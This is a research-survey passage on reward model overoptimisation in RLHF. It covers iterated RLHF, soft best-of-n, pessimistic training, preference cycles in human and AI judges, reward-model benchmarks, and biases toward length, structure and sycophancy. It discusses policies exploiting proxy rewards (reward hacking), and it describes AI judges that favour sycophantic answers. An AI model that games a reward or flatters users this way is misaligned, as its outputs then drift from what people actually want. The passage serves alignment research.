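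In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran four rounds of RLHF with a 7-billion-parameter gold model, a 410-million-parameter policy and proxies of 70 or 160 million parameters. Each round collected preferences on 1,000 instructions and trained the policy with PPO at λ = 10,000. After one round, gold reward collapsed beyond about 200 nats of divergence and fell below the base policy's level. After four rounds, it stayed positive even at high divergence. Most of the improvement came in the first three rounds, and a little overoptimisation remained in every variant.

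The best variant trained each new proxy on all the comparisons so far and restarted the policy from the base model. Continuing from the latest policy worked worst, because that policy had already overoptimised and later rounds couldn't repair it. The policy's average gold reward did not rise above zero in the third and fourth rounds, which Wolf and colleagues attribute to falling entropy. The formula of Gao and colleagues doesn't account for this damage because it uses the same coefficients in every round.

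They also tried using the proxies from all rounds together. Averaging the proxies' scores or parameters was no better than using the latest proxy alone. A more cautious rule gave each response the lowest score from any proxy. This is a form of *pessimism*, which means acting on a low estimate of the reward where the evidence is uncertain. With 160-million-parameter proxies, both the average score and the lowest score came close to the results of pooling the data but didn't surpass them. Pooling also gave the last proxy up to four times as many comparisons, which may fully explain why pooling worked well.

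An ensemble can help only if its members make different mistakes. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) reviews earlier experiments in which ensembles were more robust when their members came from separate pretraining runs than when they differed only in fine-tuning. Even separately pretrained models may share the errors that optimisation eventually exploits, and then the lowest score in the ensemble is still too high.

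### Softer selection

*Soft best-of-n* draws n responses and picks one with probability proportional to exp(λ r). At λ = 0 it returns the base policy's outputs, and as λ grows it approaches ordinary best-of-n. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a well-chosen λ avoids the decline.

In an artificial test, researchers scored 60,000 responses to one prompt and set the true reward equal to the proxy except among the top-scoring responses, where the true reward fell as the proxy rose. When this mismatch affected only the top 5% of responses, soft best-of-n achieved about 10% more true reward than best-of-n once n reached about 50. Because the researchers built in the mismatch, the test shows how much reward soft best-of-n can recover but doesn't measure how often it is needed.

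A more realistic test used a gold model trained on human preferences, proxies with 44 million parameters, and 12,600 responses to each of 800 prompts. The proxies were trained on 10,000 to 80,000 comparisons, with a quarter of the labels wrong in some runs. Where the gold reward under best-of-n peaked and then fell, soft best-of-n with the right λ kept it at the peak. Where the proxy conflicted with the gold reward from the start, the best λ was zero, which leaves the base policy unchanged.

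Finding the right λ or n requires true rewards for a sample of responses, as tail calibration does. Khalaf and colleagues' method looks for the setting at which the true reward stops rising. It relies on their theorem that under best-of-n any bounded true reward has at most one turning point as n grows, which is too strong. Suppose the average true reward at quantile u of the proxy is

1 + 0.5u − u^10 + 0.5u^100.

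The true reward rises up to the 72nd percentile, falls until about the 98th, and partly recovers at the top. Best-of-n therefore improves from n = 1 to n = 2, gets worse until n is about 60, and then improves again. A method that looks for any point of zero slope could return 60, the worst choice, instead of 2. Comparing the true reward at several values of n avoids this mistake.

The right λ may also depend on the kind of error. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) tested soft selection on models that control robots, with n = 75 and λ between 0.5 and 16. No single λ did best on both performance measures under every type of error, and the paper calls soft selection a modest remedy.

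### Pessimism during training

*Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2025) builds pessimism into direct preference optimisation. It replaces log z in the usual loss with z + log z, where z is the ratio of a response's new probability to its base probability, and limits extreme values. Making one response 1,000 times as likely while another keeps its probability corresponds to a reward gap of 6.9/λ under the usual loss and about 1,006/λ under the new one. A moderate error in the reward can therefore no longer produce an enormous change in probability.

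They prove that the resulting policy competes with any policy whose outputs the data cover well. The proof assumes that the compared responses came from the base policy. Rashidinejad and Tian (2024), in *Sail into the Headwind*, show how training can fail on other data. Suppose a poor response appears in only one comparison. If its reward is 1 below its opponent's, a Bradley-Terry judge still prefers it 27% of the time, and that chance result is then used as evidence in training. For any number of comparisons, they construct cases with three responses in which this lowers the reward by more than 0.15, on a scale from 0 to 1, with probability about 10%. Both losses can fail in this way, even when a good policy lies close to the base policy.

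Their own remedy beat direct preference optimisation by up to 13 points on AlpacaEval 2.0, a chat benchmark in which an AI model judges the answers. These scores may reflect the judge's biases, so they are weaker evidence against overoptimisation than a gold reward would be.

### Preferences that violate the Bradley-Terry model

Labels that always follow the higher gold score violate the Bradley-Terry model because their preference probabilities are 0 or 1, which no finite scores can reproduce. Aouad and colleagues compared noiseless and noisy labels and scored the resulting policies, so their experiment tests the effect of a wrong link function. Peak gold reward grew in much the same way in both cases, as the theory of the fit predicts when the two responses in each pair are independent draws from the base policy.

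Cycles are a more serious violation. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (2024) and *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) build them from UltraFeedback, whose responses have separate ratings for qualities such as honesty and helpfulness. The 2026 paper picks three responses such that A beats B on one quality, B beats C on another, and C beats A on a third. In a second dataset, it adds a fourth response that beats all three.

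Any single score gets at least one pair in each cycle wrong, so its accuracy can't exceed 67% on the first dataset or 83% on the second. Preference models that judge two responses together can learn the cycles. In the 2026 experiment, they first reached 75% on the second dataset, the result of correctly ordering the three pairs that include the dominant response and guessing on the other three. They then learned the cycle, except for one model whose representation had too few dimensions.

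Those accuracies describe the preference models' predictions, and their errors might not make a policy worse. With equal numbers of comparisons, a Bradley-Terry fit to the second dataset still ranks the dominant response first, so a strongly tilted policy would return it despite the misfit among the other three. The first dataset has no best response, so scoring a policy there requires a different standard, such as its win rate against other policies. Maura-Rivero and colleagues come closer to such a test in their controlled experiments, which compared policies trained by Nash learning and by standard RLHF. To test disagreement between people in the same way, researchers could give each simulated group its own gold model, pool the groups' comparisons, and score the policy by the groups' average reward.

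## Tests of whether human and AI judges satisfy the model's assumptions

Suppose judges usually prefer A to B and B to C. If preference probabilities come from one score per response, as in the Bradley-Terry model, judges must also prefer A to C at least half of the time, a condition called *weak stochastic transitivity*. The Bradley-Terry model also implies strong stochastic transitivity and odds that multiply along a chain of comparisons, the two stricter conditions described earlier.

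Researchers test these predictions by counting cycles, estimating the rates from repeated judgements, or fitting scores to some pairs and predicting the others.

### Why a cycle may be noise

Judges who fit the Bradley-Terry model exactly still sometimes produce cycles when they judge each pair only once. With the earlier rates of 70%, 70% and 84.5%, the chance that A beats B, B beats C and C beats A is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.155, or 7.6%. The reverse cycle has the same probability, so 15% of such triples are cyclic. This share rises to 25% if the three responses are equally good, and falls to 2% if A beats B and B beats C 90% of the time each. Because both directions are equally likely under the model, a clear excess of one direction over many repetitions is better evidence against the model than the number of cycles.

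Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011), in *Transitivity of Preferences*, give another reason to distrust counts of cyclic triples. Reversing one pair in a perfect ranking of 102 items creates one cyclic triple if the two items are two places apart, but 100 if they are the first and the last.

Finding no significant violation of transitivity doesn't show that preferences are transitive, because there may be too little data to detect a violation. Toyoda (2026), in *A Likelihood-Ratio Test for Verifying Weak Stochastic Transitivity*, reverses the usual test and treats a violation as the hypothesis to reject. By his formula, if 60% of judgements favour the better response in each of three pairs, confirming weak stochastic transitivity at the 5% level takes about 105 judgements per pair, whereas preference datasets often have only one. His method also assumes equally many judgements of every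 pair, and he leaves sparse designs to future work.

### Cycles in one person's choices

The best-known evidence that individuals have cyclic preferences is Amos Tversky's 1969 study *Intransitivity of Preferences*. He used five gambles in which larger prizes came with smaller chances of winning. From 18 volunteers he selected eight who seemed prone to cycles. Each chose from every pair of gambles 20 times, with other choices in between to limit the effects of memory. Tversky counted a person as preferring the gamble they chose more often, and concluded that people could have cyclic preferences.

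Regenwetter and colleagues object that the majority of one person's choices over time can cycle even if each choice is consistent. In their example, a professor always meets a student at the place nearest to that day's classroom. Her three classrooms give the same three rankings of meeting places as the three people in the earlier example, so over many weeks she chooses A over B, B over C, and C over A, each two thirds of the time. A majority cycle in the choices of a group, or of one person over time, therefore doesn't prove that anyone has cyclic preferences.

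Choices that come from a mixture of consistent rankings still have to satisfy

P(A over B) + P(B over C) − P(A over C) ≤ 1.

Someone who picks A over B 90% of the time and B over C 90% of the time must therefore pick A over C at least 80% of the time. A rate of 70% would violate this limit but still satisfy weak stochastic transitivity.

Six of Tversky's eight participants made choices outside such limits, but only one violation was statistically significant. An earlier reanalysis by Iverson and Falmagne in 1985, which tested weak stochastic transitivity, also found only one significant violation. Regenwetter and colleagues then repeated the experiment with 18 unselected students and three sets of gambles. Of the 54 resulting sets of choices, two violated the limits significantly, both from the same student. Another student's choices on one set of gambles did not violate the limits significantly,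 even though 55 of 200 triples were cyclic, slightly more than coin-flipping would give on average. In simulations the test detected 77% of randomly generated violations, so low power is unlikely to explain why so few violations were significant.

The critique gives good reason to think that individuals are mostly consistent at any one moment. This is much weaker support for the Bradley-Terry model, because no set of scores can reproduce the professor's choices, even though every choice comes from a consistent ranking.

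### People comparing model responses

The equivalent experiment on language models would have people repeatedly compare every pair among several responses to one prompt. No widely used public dataset appears to contain such comparisons. Collecting rankings instead wouldn't help, since a ranking can't contain a cycle. The cyclic data in *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* are artificial. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) cites the Condorcet paradox as a demonstration that many real-world preferences are cyclic, but the paradox shows only that such cycles are possible. It remains unknown how often human preferences between responses to one prompt form cycles, and whether such cycles would come from differences between people or from changes in one person's preferences.

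The closest large test uses Chatbot Arena, a public site where users vote between two anonymous models' answers to a prompt they wrote. *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (Bakshi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.8 million votes on 129 models to check whether the log-odds of one model beating another equal the difference in their scores, or whether some kinds of pair need a multiplier.

| Relation between the two models | Multiplier on the log-odds |
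|---|---|
| Unrelated (the reference) | 1 |
| Same developer, different generation | 1.12 |
| Same generation, different size | 1.26 |
| Versions of one model | 1.37 |

For example, Llama 3 70B beat the smaller Llama 3 8B in 64.7% of the decisive votes between them, while their results against other models implied 60.3%. This is probably because related models share most of their quirks, which cancel in a direct comparison, so the few real differences decide it. The effect depends partly on how ties are counted, since ties are more common between related models. If a tie counts as half a win for each side, the largest multiplier falls to 1.19. A smaller set of newer votes provides weaker evidence of the same effect.

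These multipliers change the size of the gaps between scores without reversing any pair, but they can break strong stochastic transitivity. Suppose A and B are versions of the same model and C is unrelated. If A scores 1 above B and B scores 0.2 above C, A beats B 80% of the time but beats C only 77%.

Bakshi and colleagues also tried models that allow cycles, but these predicted held-out votes hardly any better. This is evidence against substantial cycles between chatbots, although each chatbot's results are averaged over many prompts, which could hide cycles on individual prompts. The researchers hypothesize that reward-model data have a similar problem, because they mix pairs of responses from one policy with pairs from different models. If so, the fitted gaps would depend on how similar the compared responses were, which matters more for the exponential tilt than for best-of-n.

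### AI judges that compare responses

Repeated judgements are easy to collect from AI judges, so there are more direct measurements. Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, used AlpacaEval, a set of varied instructions. For each of four sets of three models, the judge compared the models' answers to each instruction in pairs, twice in each order, and the researchers averaged the probabilities it output. GPT-4-Turbo's preferences formed a cycle on 4.0% to 8.5% of instructions, most often when the three models were similar in quality. The weaker GPT-3.5-Turbo's preferences formed a cycle on 21% to 23% of instructions in every set, close to the 25% expected from random choices.

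Some of these cycles come from position bias, a tendency to favour an answer because of where it appears. If a judge always picks the first answer, averaging over both orders leaves no overall preference, so tiny differences decide the result. Xu and colleagues conclude that position bias contributes substantially but isn't the only cause. When they averaged GPT-4-Turbo's preferences over all instructions, no cycles remained among 20 models, so a consistent leaderboard can hide cycles on single prompts.

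Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) studied the kind of judge that supplies rewards during training in *Voting with the Graph*. Their *cycle incidence rate* is the share of prompts on which the judge's comparisons of four responses contain at least one cycle. The abstract lists rates of 5% to 9% across leading models, including 5.0% for GPT-5.2 and 8.2% for DeepSeek-V3.2, but a later passage gives a maximum of 6.7%.

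Two other measurements use different denominators. *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability* (2026) counts cyclic triples among eight summaries of each of 30 documents. *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026), which covers long answers to questions, counts only triples in which two of the comparisons form a chain that the third can confirm or contradict. The results are easier to compare after calculating what a judge choosing at random would score.

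| Source | What the rate counts | AI judges | Coin-flipping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | Cyclic triples | 4.0–8.5% (GPT-4-Turbo), 21–23% (GPT-3.5-Turbo) | 25% |
| *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability* | Cyclic triples | 0.8–4.1% | 25% |
| *LFQA-HP-1M* | Broken chains | 4.7% (GPT-4o), 12.2% (Llama-4), 15.3% (Gemini-2.5) | 50% |
| Liu and colleagues | Sets of four with any cycle | 5–9% | 62.5% |

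On average, most of these judges are far more consistent than chance, but they are much less consistent in some cases. In *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability*, between 33% and 50% of documents had at least one cycle. Mistral-Small produced cycles in 30% of triples on its worst document, about as many as coin-flipping would.

Liu and colleagues' noise model assumes that cycles come mainly from random error, which the cycle rate alone can't establish. Repeating the judgements would help test this, because averaging removes random cycles and leaves systematic ones. To deal with cycles, they discard comparisons that conflict with an approximate best overall order and compute rewards from the rest. A 14-billion-parameter model trained this way scored 52.9 on the Arena-Hard benchmark, against 48.4 with rewards taken directly from pairwise comparisons and 52.0 with Elo ratings, which use the same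 logistic formula as Bradley-Terry. The scores are uncertain by about 1 point, so the 0.9-point advantage over Elo is too small to show that cycles need special treatment. Similarly, in *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability*, removing cycles beat a simple ranking by win rate for only one of four judges.

### Models asked for their own preferences

Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, asked seven open-weight models to choose the funnier of two jokes, the person a self-driving car should sacrifice, the larger of two US cities, and the isotope with the longer half-life. The models' answers were not labels for training data. Each task had 50 items, and every model compared all 1,225 pairs repeatedly, under four prompt wordings and in both orders.

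The researchers ordered the items by Borda score. For each set of three items, they measured how far the probability of preferring the highest to the lowest fell below the larger of the other two preference probabilities. To estimate the shortfall from noise alone, they fitted an increasing curve from Borda gaps to preference probabilities and simulated 1,000 datasets from it. The real shortfall was significantly larger than the simulated one for nearly every combination of model and task, and the excess persisted when they held wording and order fixed. The typical excess ranged from 0.02 percentage points, for Qwen 3.6 35B on city populations, to 9 points, for OLMo 3 7B on the moral dilemmas, so some of the significant differences have no practical importance.

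Chawla and colleagues conclude that no single ordering can explain the choices, whatever increasing link function is used. Their test supports a narrower conclusion because it substitutes Borda gaps for the unknown score gaps, an approximation that works best when the scores are close together. It also assumes that errors on different items are independent, but similar items may share errors, as related chatbots seem to. The researchers acknowledge that they can't distinguish shared errors from several orderings.

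They propose instead that each choice comes from one of up to five sets of Bradley-Terry scores, picked at random, or, with some probability, from a coin flip. They fitted this mixture to four fifths of the pairs and used it to predict the choices in the remaining fifth. It matched or beat a single set of scores in most cases, with the largest gains on half-lives and moral dilemmas.

A mixture can't be the whole explanation, however. On the moral dilemmas, the fit for Gemma 4 31B put all the weight on one ordering, yet its choices still showed an excess shortfall of 3 percentage points. Different orderings can also reflect confusion about facts rather than different values. DeepSeek-R1 14B, for example, placed Denver third by population in two of its orderings and 41st in another. On the moral dilemmas, a fit to human answers put 59% of the weight on an ordering that spared children and pregnant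 women, and 26% on one that favoured people such as doctors and executives. These groups are plausible, but they depend on the assumed Bradley-Terry form, because pooled comparisons alone don't show who holds which ranking.

*Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) likewise found that models' choices between violations of moral principles often didn't fit an ordinal scale. Neither study shows how often a judge would be inconsistent when comparing the quality of two responses.

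### Agreement between annotators

In *TaP* (2025), people who compared 300 pairs of responses agreed with one another nearly 80% of the time, while AI judges did so more than 90% of the time. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) reports agreement of 81% for human annotation and 75% for AI annotation on objective items, and 76% and 63% on subjective ones. High agreement between AI judges may partly reflect a shared bias, such as a preference for typical text.

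The Bradley-Terry model predicts some disagreement between annotators, so disagreement isn't evidence against it. If a share p of annotators prefers one response, two random annotators agree with probability p² + (1 − p)². An average agreement of 80% could mean a split of about 89% to 11% on every pair of responses, or unanimity on 60% of pairs and an even split on the other 40%. These two datasets would produce very different reward gaps.

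How annotators are selected also affects agreement rates. According to *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026), OpenAI used 75% agreement with its own researchers as a soft cut-off when hiring annotators for InstructGPT. Agreement within such a group is weak evidence of agreement among users.

### Labels that are not stable opinions

One person may also give different answers on different days. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated 75 comparisons after three days and preferred the same response 68% of the time. The rate was 74% when they had first called one response much better and 59% when they had called it slightly better, but chance could explain this difference in so small a sample. If each choice were an independent draw, a 68% repeat rate would mean that people picked the favoured response 80% of the time. Some of the apparent disagreement between people may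 therefore come from individuals changing their own answers.

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that some labels express no preference. They borrow the term *non-attitude* from survey research, where Converse reported in 1964 that many people gave nearly random answers when asked the same political question months apart. In PRISM, a dataset of rated chatbot responses, one person rated the same reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on three occasions. The researchers examined 44 cases in which someone's ratings of an identical exchange differed by at least 15 points, and classified 57% as non-attitudes. Because these cases were selected for inconsistency, the 57% doesn't show how common non-attitudes are in the whole dataset.

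The researchers also used PluriHarms, in which people rate how harmful a prompt is. Overall, 36% of paired ratings differed by 15 points or more, but over half of those pairs involved prompts that the researchers thought should differ in harm. Among pairs with equivalent meaning, 29% differed by more than 15 points and 17% by more than 30. One annotator rated two requests for help sabotaging a nuclear reactor at 100 and 0. These results are indirect evidence about pairwise labels, because ratings can drift without changing which of two responses a person prefers.

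If non-attitudes were coin flips, they would shrink the gaps between the responses' fitted rewards without changing their order. Suppose 20% of judgements are coin flips. A true preference probability of 70% becomes 66%, which shrinks the fitted gap by 22%, while 99% becomes 89%, which shrinks it by 54%. With unlimited data and every pair compared equally often, best-of-n would be unaffected, but the exponential tilt would favour the best responses less strongly than it should.

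Ghafouri and colleagues find, however, that the inconsistency is not symmetric. In PluriHarms, the more consistent half of annotators gave harm ratings 13 points higher on average, and removing the most inconsistent annotators changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. Part of this may be an artefact of the scale, because someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. The researchers leave open whether filtering or reweighting annotators by consistency would produce a better reward model.

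## Measured errors of trained reward models and tuned policies

Developers usually test a reward model on comparisons held out from its training data and measure its accuracy, the share of pairs it orders correctly. Random guessing gives 50% accuracy. Accuracy does not measure the gaps between scores.

When individual annotators decide which response is better, their disagreements limit the accuracy any model can reach. If annotators split 70/30 on every pair, a model that always picks the majority's choice matches only 70% of individual judgements. Many benchmarks therefore use responses that are demonstrably right or wrong.

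### Benchmark scores

A reward model can have a high score on one benchmark and a mediocre score on another. *Fast-Slow Thinking RM* (2026) lists four reward models that score 90% to 95% on RewardBench, the most widely used test, but only 68% to 72% on RM-Bench, which tests whether a model detects subtle errors and ignores attractive formatting. In the hard part of RM-Bench, the wrong answer has the more attractive style. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) reports that three of the four score between 42% and 50% there, so style outweighs correctness more often than not. Newer models do far better, and the best in the same table reaches 93.5%.

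*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is a harder successor to RewardBench, built from 1,865 prompts, about 70% of them previously unreleased questions from real users. In most of the test, the model must score the one correct response above three wrong ones, so guessing gives 25%. The table shows some of the leading models. The first and last score columns are for reward models, and the middle two are for language models acting as judges.

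| Part of the test | Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | LMUnit-Qwen2.5-72B | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 84.6 | 87.2 | 75.5 | 79.9 |
| Precise instructions | 66.3 | 54.4 | 61.9 | 50.0 |
| Mathematics | 77.6 | 72.7 | 89.8 | 77.0 |
| Safety | 96.7 | 91.3 | 88.1 | 94.0 |
| Staying on topic | 98.4 | 96.8 | 80.5 | 96.4 |
| Ties | 81.2 | 90.1 | 81.1 | 72.9 |
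| Average | 84.1 | 82.1 | 79.5 | 78.4 |

The top score, 84.1%, dates from 2025, and newer systems may have passed it. For example, *Skill-RM* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a judge that looks up grading criteria and runs checks before it decides, and reports that it does better than ordinary AI judges.

The row for ties covers questions with several equally good answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow. A model does well if it scores every correct answer above every wrong one, and if the gap between the two groups is wider than the spread among the correct answers. This is the only part of the benchmark that tests the size of the gaps between scores. If a model fails it, a policy strongly tilted by that model's scores would favour one colour for no reason.

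Leading models score about 20 points lower on RewardBench 2 than on the original RewardBench, partly because the new format requires them to rank the correct response above three wrong ones instead of one. For example, Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B-v0.2 orders 94.3% of the original pairs correctly. If its errors against three wrong responses were independent, it would rank the correct response above all three 84% of the time. It scores 75.3%, so on that assumption the format accounts for about 10 of the 19 points lost and harder material for the other 9.

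Accuracy is also lower when the right answer depends on the user, as we'd expect from a score that doesn't depend on who is asking. In *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), the best frontier model, Gemini 3 Flash, doesn't exceed 76% in any domain.

### Whether accuracy predicts the quality of the policy

Benchmark accuracy predicts best-of-n performance well. Malik and colleagues sampled 16 responses to each prompt from one base policy, used each of 113 reward models to select the highest-scoring response, and measured the results on seven tasks that included mathematics, programming and factual questions. Average performance had a correlation of 0.87 with the RewardBench 2 score. *RM-Bench* (2024) reports a similar relationship for mathematics and code. However, the 113 models ranged from weak to strong, so the correlation is little evidence of whether a two-point lead among the best models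 is meaningful. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found a negative correlation between the original RewardBench score and the performance of the tuned policy among the top models of 2024.

Accuracy predicts the results of reinforcement learning much less well. Malik and colleagues also used 17 reward models to train the same base policy with PPO at λ = 20. The base policy averaged 54.1 on nine tasks, and a version tuned with DPO on similar preference data averaged 60.3. PPO roughly matched the DPO version with every suitable reward model that scored between 49.8 and 68.5 on the benchmark, so a gap of almost 19 points in accuracy had little effect on the policy. Malik and colleagues report the best checkpoint from each set of runs, which hides any later decline from overoptimisation. A more accurate reward model might still have allowed longer training before performance declined.

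Some of the most accurate reward models barely improved the policy. These reward models had started from a different language model than the policy, or had been trained on different prompts from those used in PPO. The difference in starting model had the larger effect, and changing λ to about 31 didn't remove it. Malik and colleagues therefore advise developers to apply a high-scoring reward model's training recipe to their own base model instead of downloading the finished reward model. The benchmark's responses come mostly from 20 different language models, while PPO requires correct scores for the outputs of one policy as it changes.

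Accuracy also doesn't measure how strongly a reward model distinguishes between the responses the policy is likely to produce. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) found in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that the result of RLHF depends on the variance of the scores on a policy's outputs for a given prompt, as well as on accuracy. This fits the earlier result that the mean reward rises with λ at a rate equal to the reward's variance. If all likely responses get nearly the same score, a small increase in λ hardly changes the policy.

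The following example has one reward model that orders every pair correctly and another that gets one pair in three wrong.

| Response | Base probability | True reward | Score from the accurate model | Score from the less accurate model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poor | 60% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Good | 39.9% | 1 | 0.05 | 2 |
| Excellent | 0.1% | 2 | 2 | 1 |

The base policy's average true reward is 0.40. At λ = 1, tilting by the accurate model raises it only to 0.42, while tilting by the less accurate one raises it to 0.83. The accurate model starts to give the higher average at about λ = 3.2, once the excellent response has become common. Actual training would probably take longer to reach that point, because the policy initially produces the excellent response only once in 1,000 samples. Developers could raise λ, but the same λ would apply to other prompts, where the gaps may already be wide.

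### Same data, different base models

A reward model's accuracy can depend as much on the language model it starts from as on its preference data. In controlled comparisons by Malik and colleagues, reward models built on Qwen 2.5 7B judged mathematics better than models ten times as large built on Llama. Preference data mattered more in other areas. The Skywork collection helped with safety and staying on topic, the Tulu collection helped with factuality, and combining the two gave the best average score for every base model.

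Two 8-billion-parameter models in the Skywork-Reward-V2 series differ mainly in their base model. On RM-Bench, the one built on Llama 3.1 averages 92.8% and the one built on Qwen3 averages 82.6%. The choice of base model would therefore change which response wins in 10% to 25% of pairs. The figure is 10% if the Qwen3 model also makes every error the Llama model makes, and 25% if they never make the same error.

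Published accuracies can also differ because of the evaluation. *Patterning in Practice* compares reward models trained on version 0.2 of the Skywork data and reports RM-Bench averages of 66.9% for the one built on Gemma 2 9B, 67.6% for Gemma 2 27B and 64.7% for Llama 3.1 8B. *Fast-Slow Thinking RM* reports 72.1% for the same Llama model, above the 70.0% for the larger Gemma model. The lower Llama average may be a mistake. It includes a score of 70.5% on the easy part, below the 74.2% on the normal part, which is suspicious because style favours the right answer on the easy part. An easy score of about 93% would reconcile the two averages.

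Different random seeds probably cause less disagreement between reward models than different base models do, as the earlier finding on ensembles from separate pretraining runs suggests. Reward models trained on the same or related preference data can also share errors, so agreement between them is weak evidence that they are right. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) notes that the model with the highest RewardBench score in its sample, 95.0%, has training data related to that of another leading model.

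### A controlled test of five biases

Benchmark accuracy doesn't show why a reward model makes mistakes. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) tested five features that might raise a response's score without improving the response: length, structure (such as bullet points), jargon, sycophancy and vagueness. A correlation between length and score wouldn't show that a reward model favors length itself, because longer answers often contain more information.

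For each feature, the researchers had a language model rewrite an answer to each of 100 questions to add more of the feature, then rewrite the result to remove it. They compared the two rewrites with each other, rather than with the original, because rewriting can also change a text in unintended ways that would be mixed with the effect of the feature.

Three people judged each pair, and their majority choice counted as the human preference. The researchers calculated two rates for each preference model. *Skew* is the share of pairs in which the model prefers the version with more of the feature. *Miscalibration* is the share of pairs in which the model's choice differs from the human majority. It does not measure whether stated probabilities are accurate, as the term usually implies.

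Four reward models trained on the Skywork data preferred the structured version in 89.5% of pairs and the longer version in 60.1%. They disagreed with people on 39.4% of all pairs, and on more than half of the pairs for vagueness and jargon. They disagreed least on structure, at about 15%, because people preferred the structured version nearly as often as the models did. Three AI judges, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, preferred the sycophantic version about 75% to 85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people.

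The reward models preferred sycophantic responses about as often as people did, but disagreed with people on about 40% of the response pairs. Random choice would produce 50% disagreement, so the reward models were only slightly better than chance at predicting which sycophantic responses people would like.

Some of the miscalibration comes from noise in the human verdicts. If 70% of people prefer one response, the majority vote of three people will favor the other 22% of the time, so even a model that always agreed with most people would show 22% miscalibration on such pairs. People could also declare a tie, which the formula counts as a vote against the version with the added feature. The reported rates therefore probably overstate the reward models' real errors, although noise alone can't easily explain rates above 50%.

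Skew measures how consistently a feature raises the score but not by how much. In 2,500 Skywork training examples, annotators chose the structured response 65.5% of the time when only one was structured, and the response with jargon 54.4% of the time when only one had it. If a Bradley-Terry fit turned these rates into fixed bonuses, structure would add 0.64 to the score and jargon would add 0.18. Each bonus would produce a skew of 100% in pairs that differed only in that feature, but at λ = 10 the structure bonus would multiply a response's odds by about 600 and the jargon bonus by about 6. A weak preference in the training data can thus become a strong one in the policy. These bonuses are only an illustration, because the real training pairs differ in many other ways.

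Bharadwaj and colleagues tried to repair the reward models with additional training data. They took pairs in which neither response had the feature, asked GPT-4o to add it to the rejected response, and labelled the original chosen response as better than the new version. They then fine-tuned the reward models on a mix of these pairs and ordinary examples from Chatbot Arena.

| Feature | Change in miscalibration (percentage points) |
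|---|---|
| Vagueness | −22.8 |
| Jargon | −17.1 |
| Length | −3.4 |
| Sycophancy | +3.8 |
| Structure | +4.7 |

Average miscalibration fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and the average difference in skew between models and people fell from 20.5 to 10.0 points. The researchers attribute the two increases, for structure and sycophancy, to overcorrection, because before the repair the reward models preferred structure about as often as people did and sycophancy slightly less often. With 100 pairs per feature, increases of this size could also be due to chance, but the method makes overcorrection likely. Every new pair adds the feature to a response that had already lost, so in these pairs the feature appears only on the losing side, whether or not people dislike it. It seems better to apply the repair only to features that the model prefers more often than people do.

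Scores on RewardBench hardly changed, which suggests that the benchmark is insensitive to these biases. The researchers didn't tune a policy with the repaired models, so it is unclear how much the repair would improve a policy's outputs.

### How tuned policies rank the pairs

A tuned policy also ranks responses by the probability it assigns them. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (Chen, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) defines *ranking accuracy* as the share of pairs in which the policy gives the preferred response the higher probability. Most preference-tuned models in the study, including Llama 2 7B Chat and Gemma 7B IT, scored below 60% on common datasets. On one dataset, four models scored between 40% and 42%. Preferred responses tend to be longer, which lowers their probability, but dividing the log-probability by length raised the scores only to 53% or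 54%.

This measure differs from the accuracy of DPO's implicit reward, which depends on how much tuning has changed a response's probability from its value under the base policy. A tuned policy can therefore raise the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one and still assign it a lower probability. For example, tuning might reduce the odds in favour of the rejected response from 1,000,000:1 to 1,000:1. The implicit reward would then be higher for the preferred response, even though the policy still ranks the rejected one first.

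Even perfect training doesn't guarantee a correct ranking, because the exact tilt starts from the base policy's odds. If a share α of Bradley-Terry judges prefers one response, the tilt multiplies its odds by (α / (1 − α))^λ. With α = 70% and λ = 10, the factor is about 4,800, too small to reverse base odds of a million to one against it. Chen and colleagues used this formula to calculate the ranking accuracy of perfect training. For the four models, the median over a range of λ was between 93% and 99% without correction for length, and between 73% and 98% with it. The real policies fell 19 to 59 points short. The ideal figures depend partly on how unanimous pairs are treated. The formula gives infinite odds when α = 1, so the researchers replaced 1 with a slightly smaller number. This assumes that nearly everyone agrees, which agreement among a few raters doesn't show.

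To see why DPO has trouble correcting a ranking, let c be the base policy's log-odds in favour of the rejected response. The reward gap implied by the current policy is its log-odds in favour of the preferred response plus c, all divided by λ. The ranking becomes correct when those log-odds reach zero, so the gap must reach c/λ, and the DPO loss on the pair must fall to

−log σ(c/λ).

The loss on every pair starts at 0.693. The table shows how far it must fall at λ = 10.

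| Base odds for the rejected response | c | Loss at which the ranking becomes correct | Preference probability implied by the policy at that point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.7 to 1 | 1 | 0.644 | 52.5% |
| 148 to 1 | 5 | 0.474 | 62% |
| 485 million to 1 | 20 | 0.127 | 88% |
| 5 × 10^21 to 1 | 50 | 0.007 | 99.3% |

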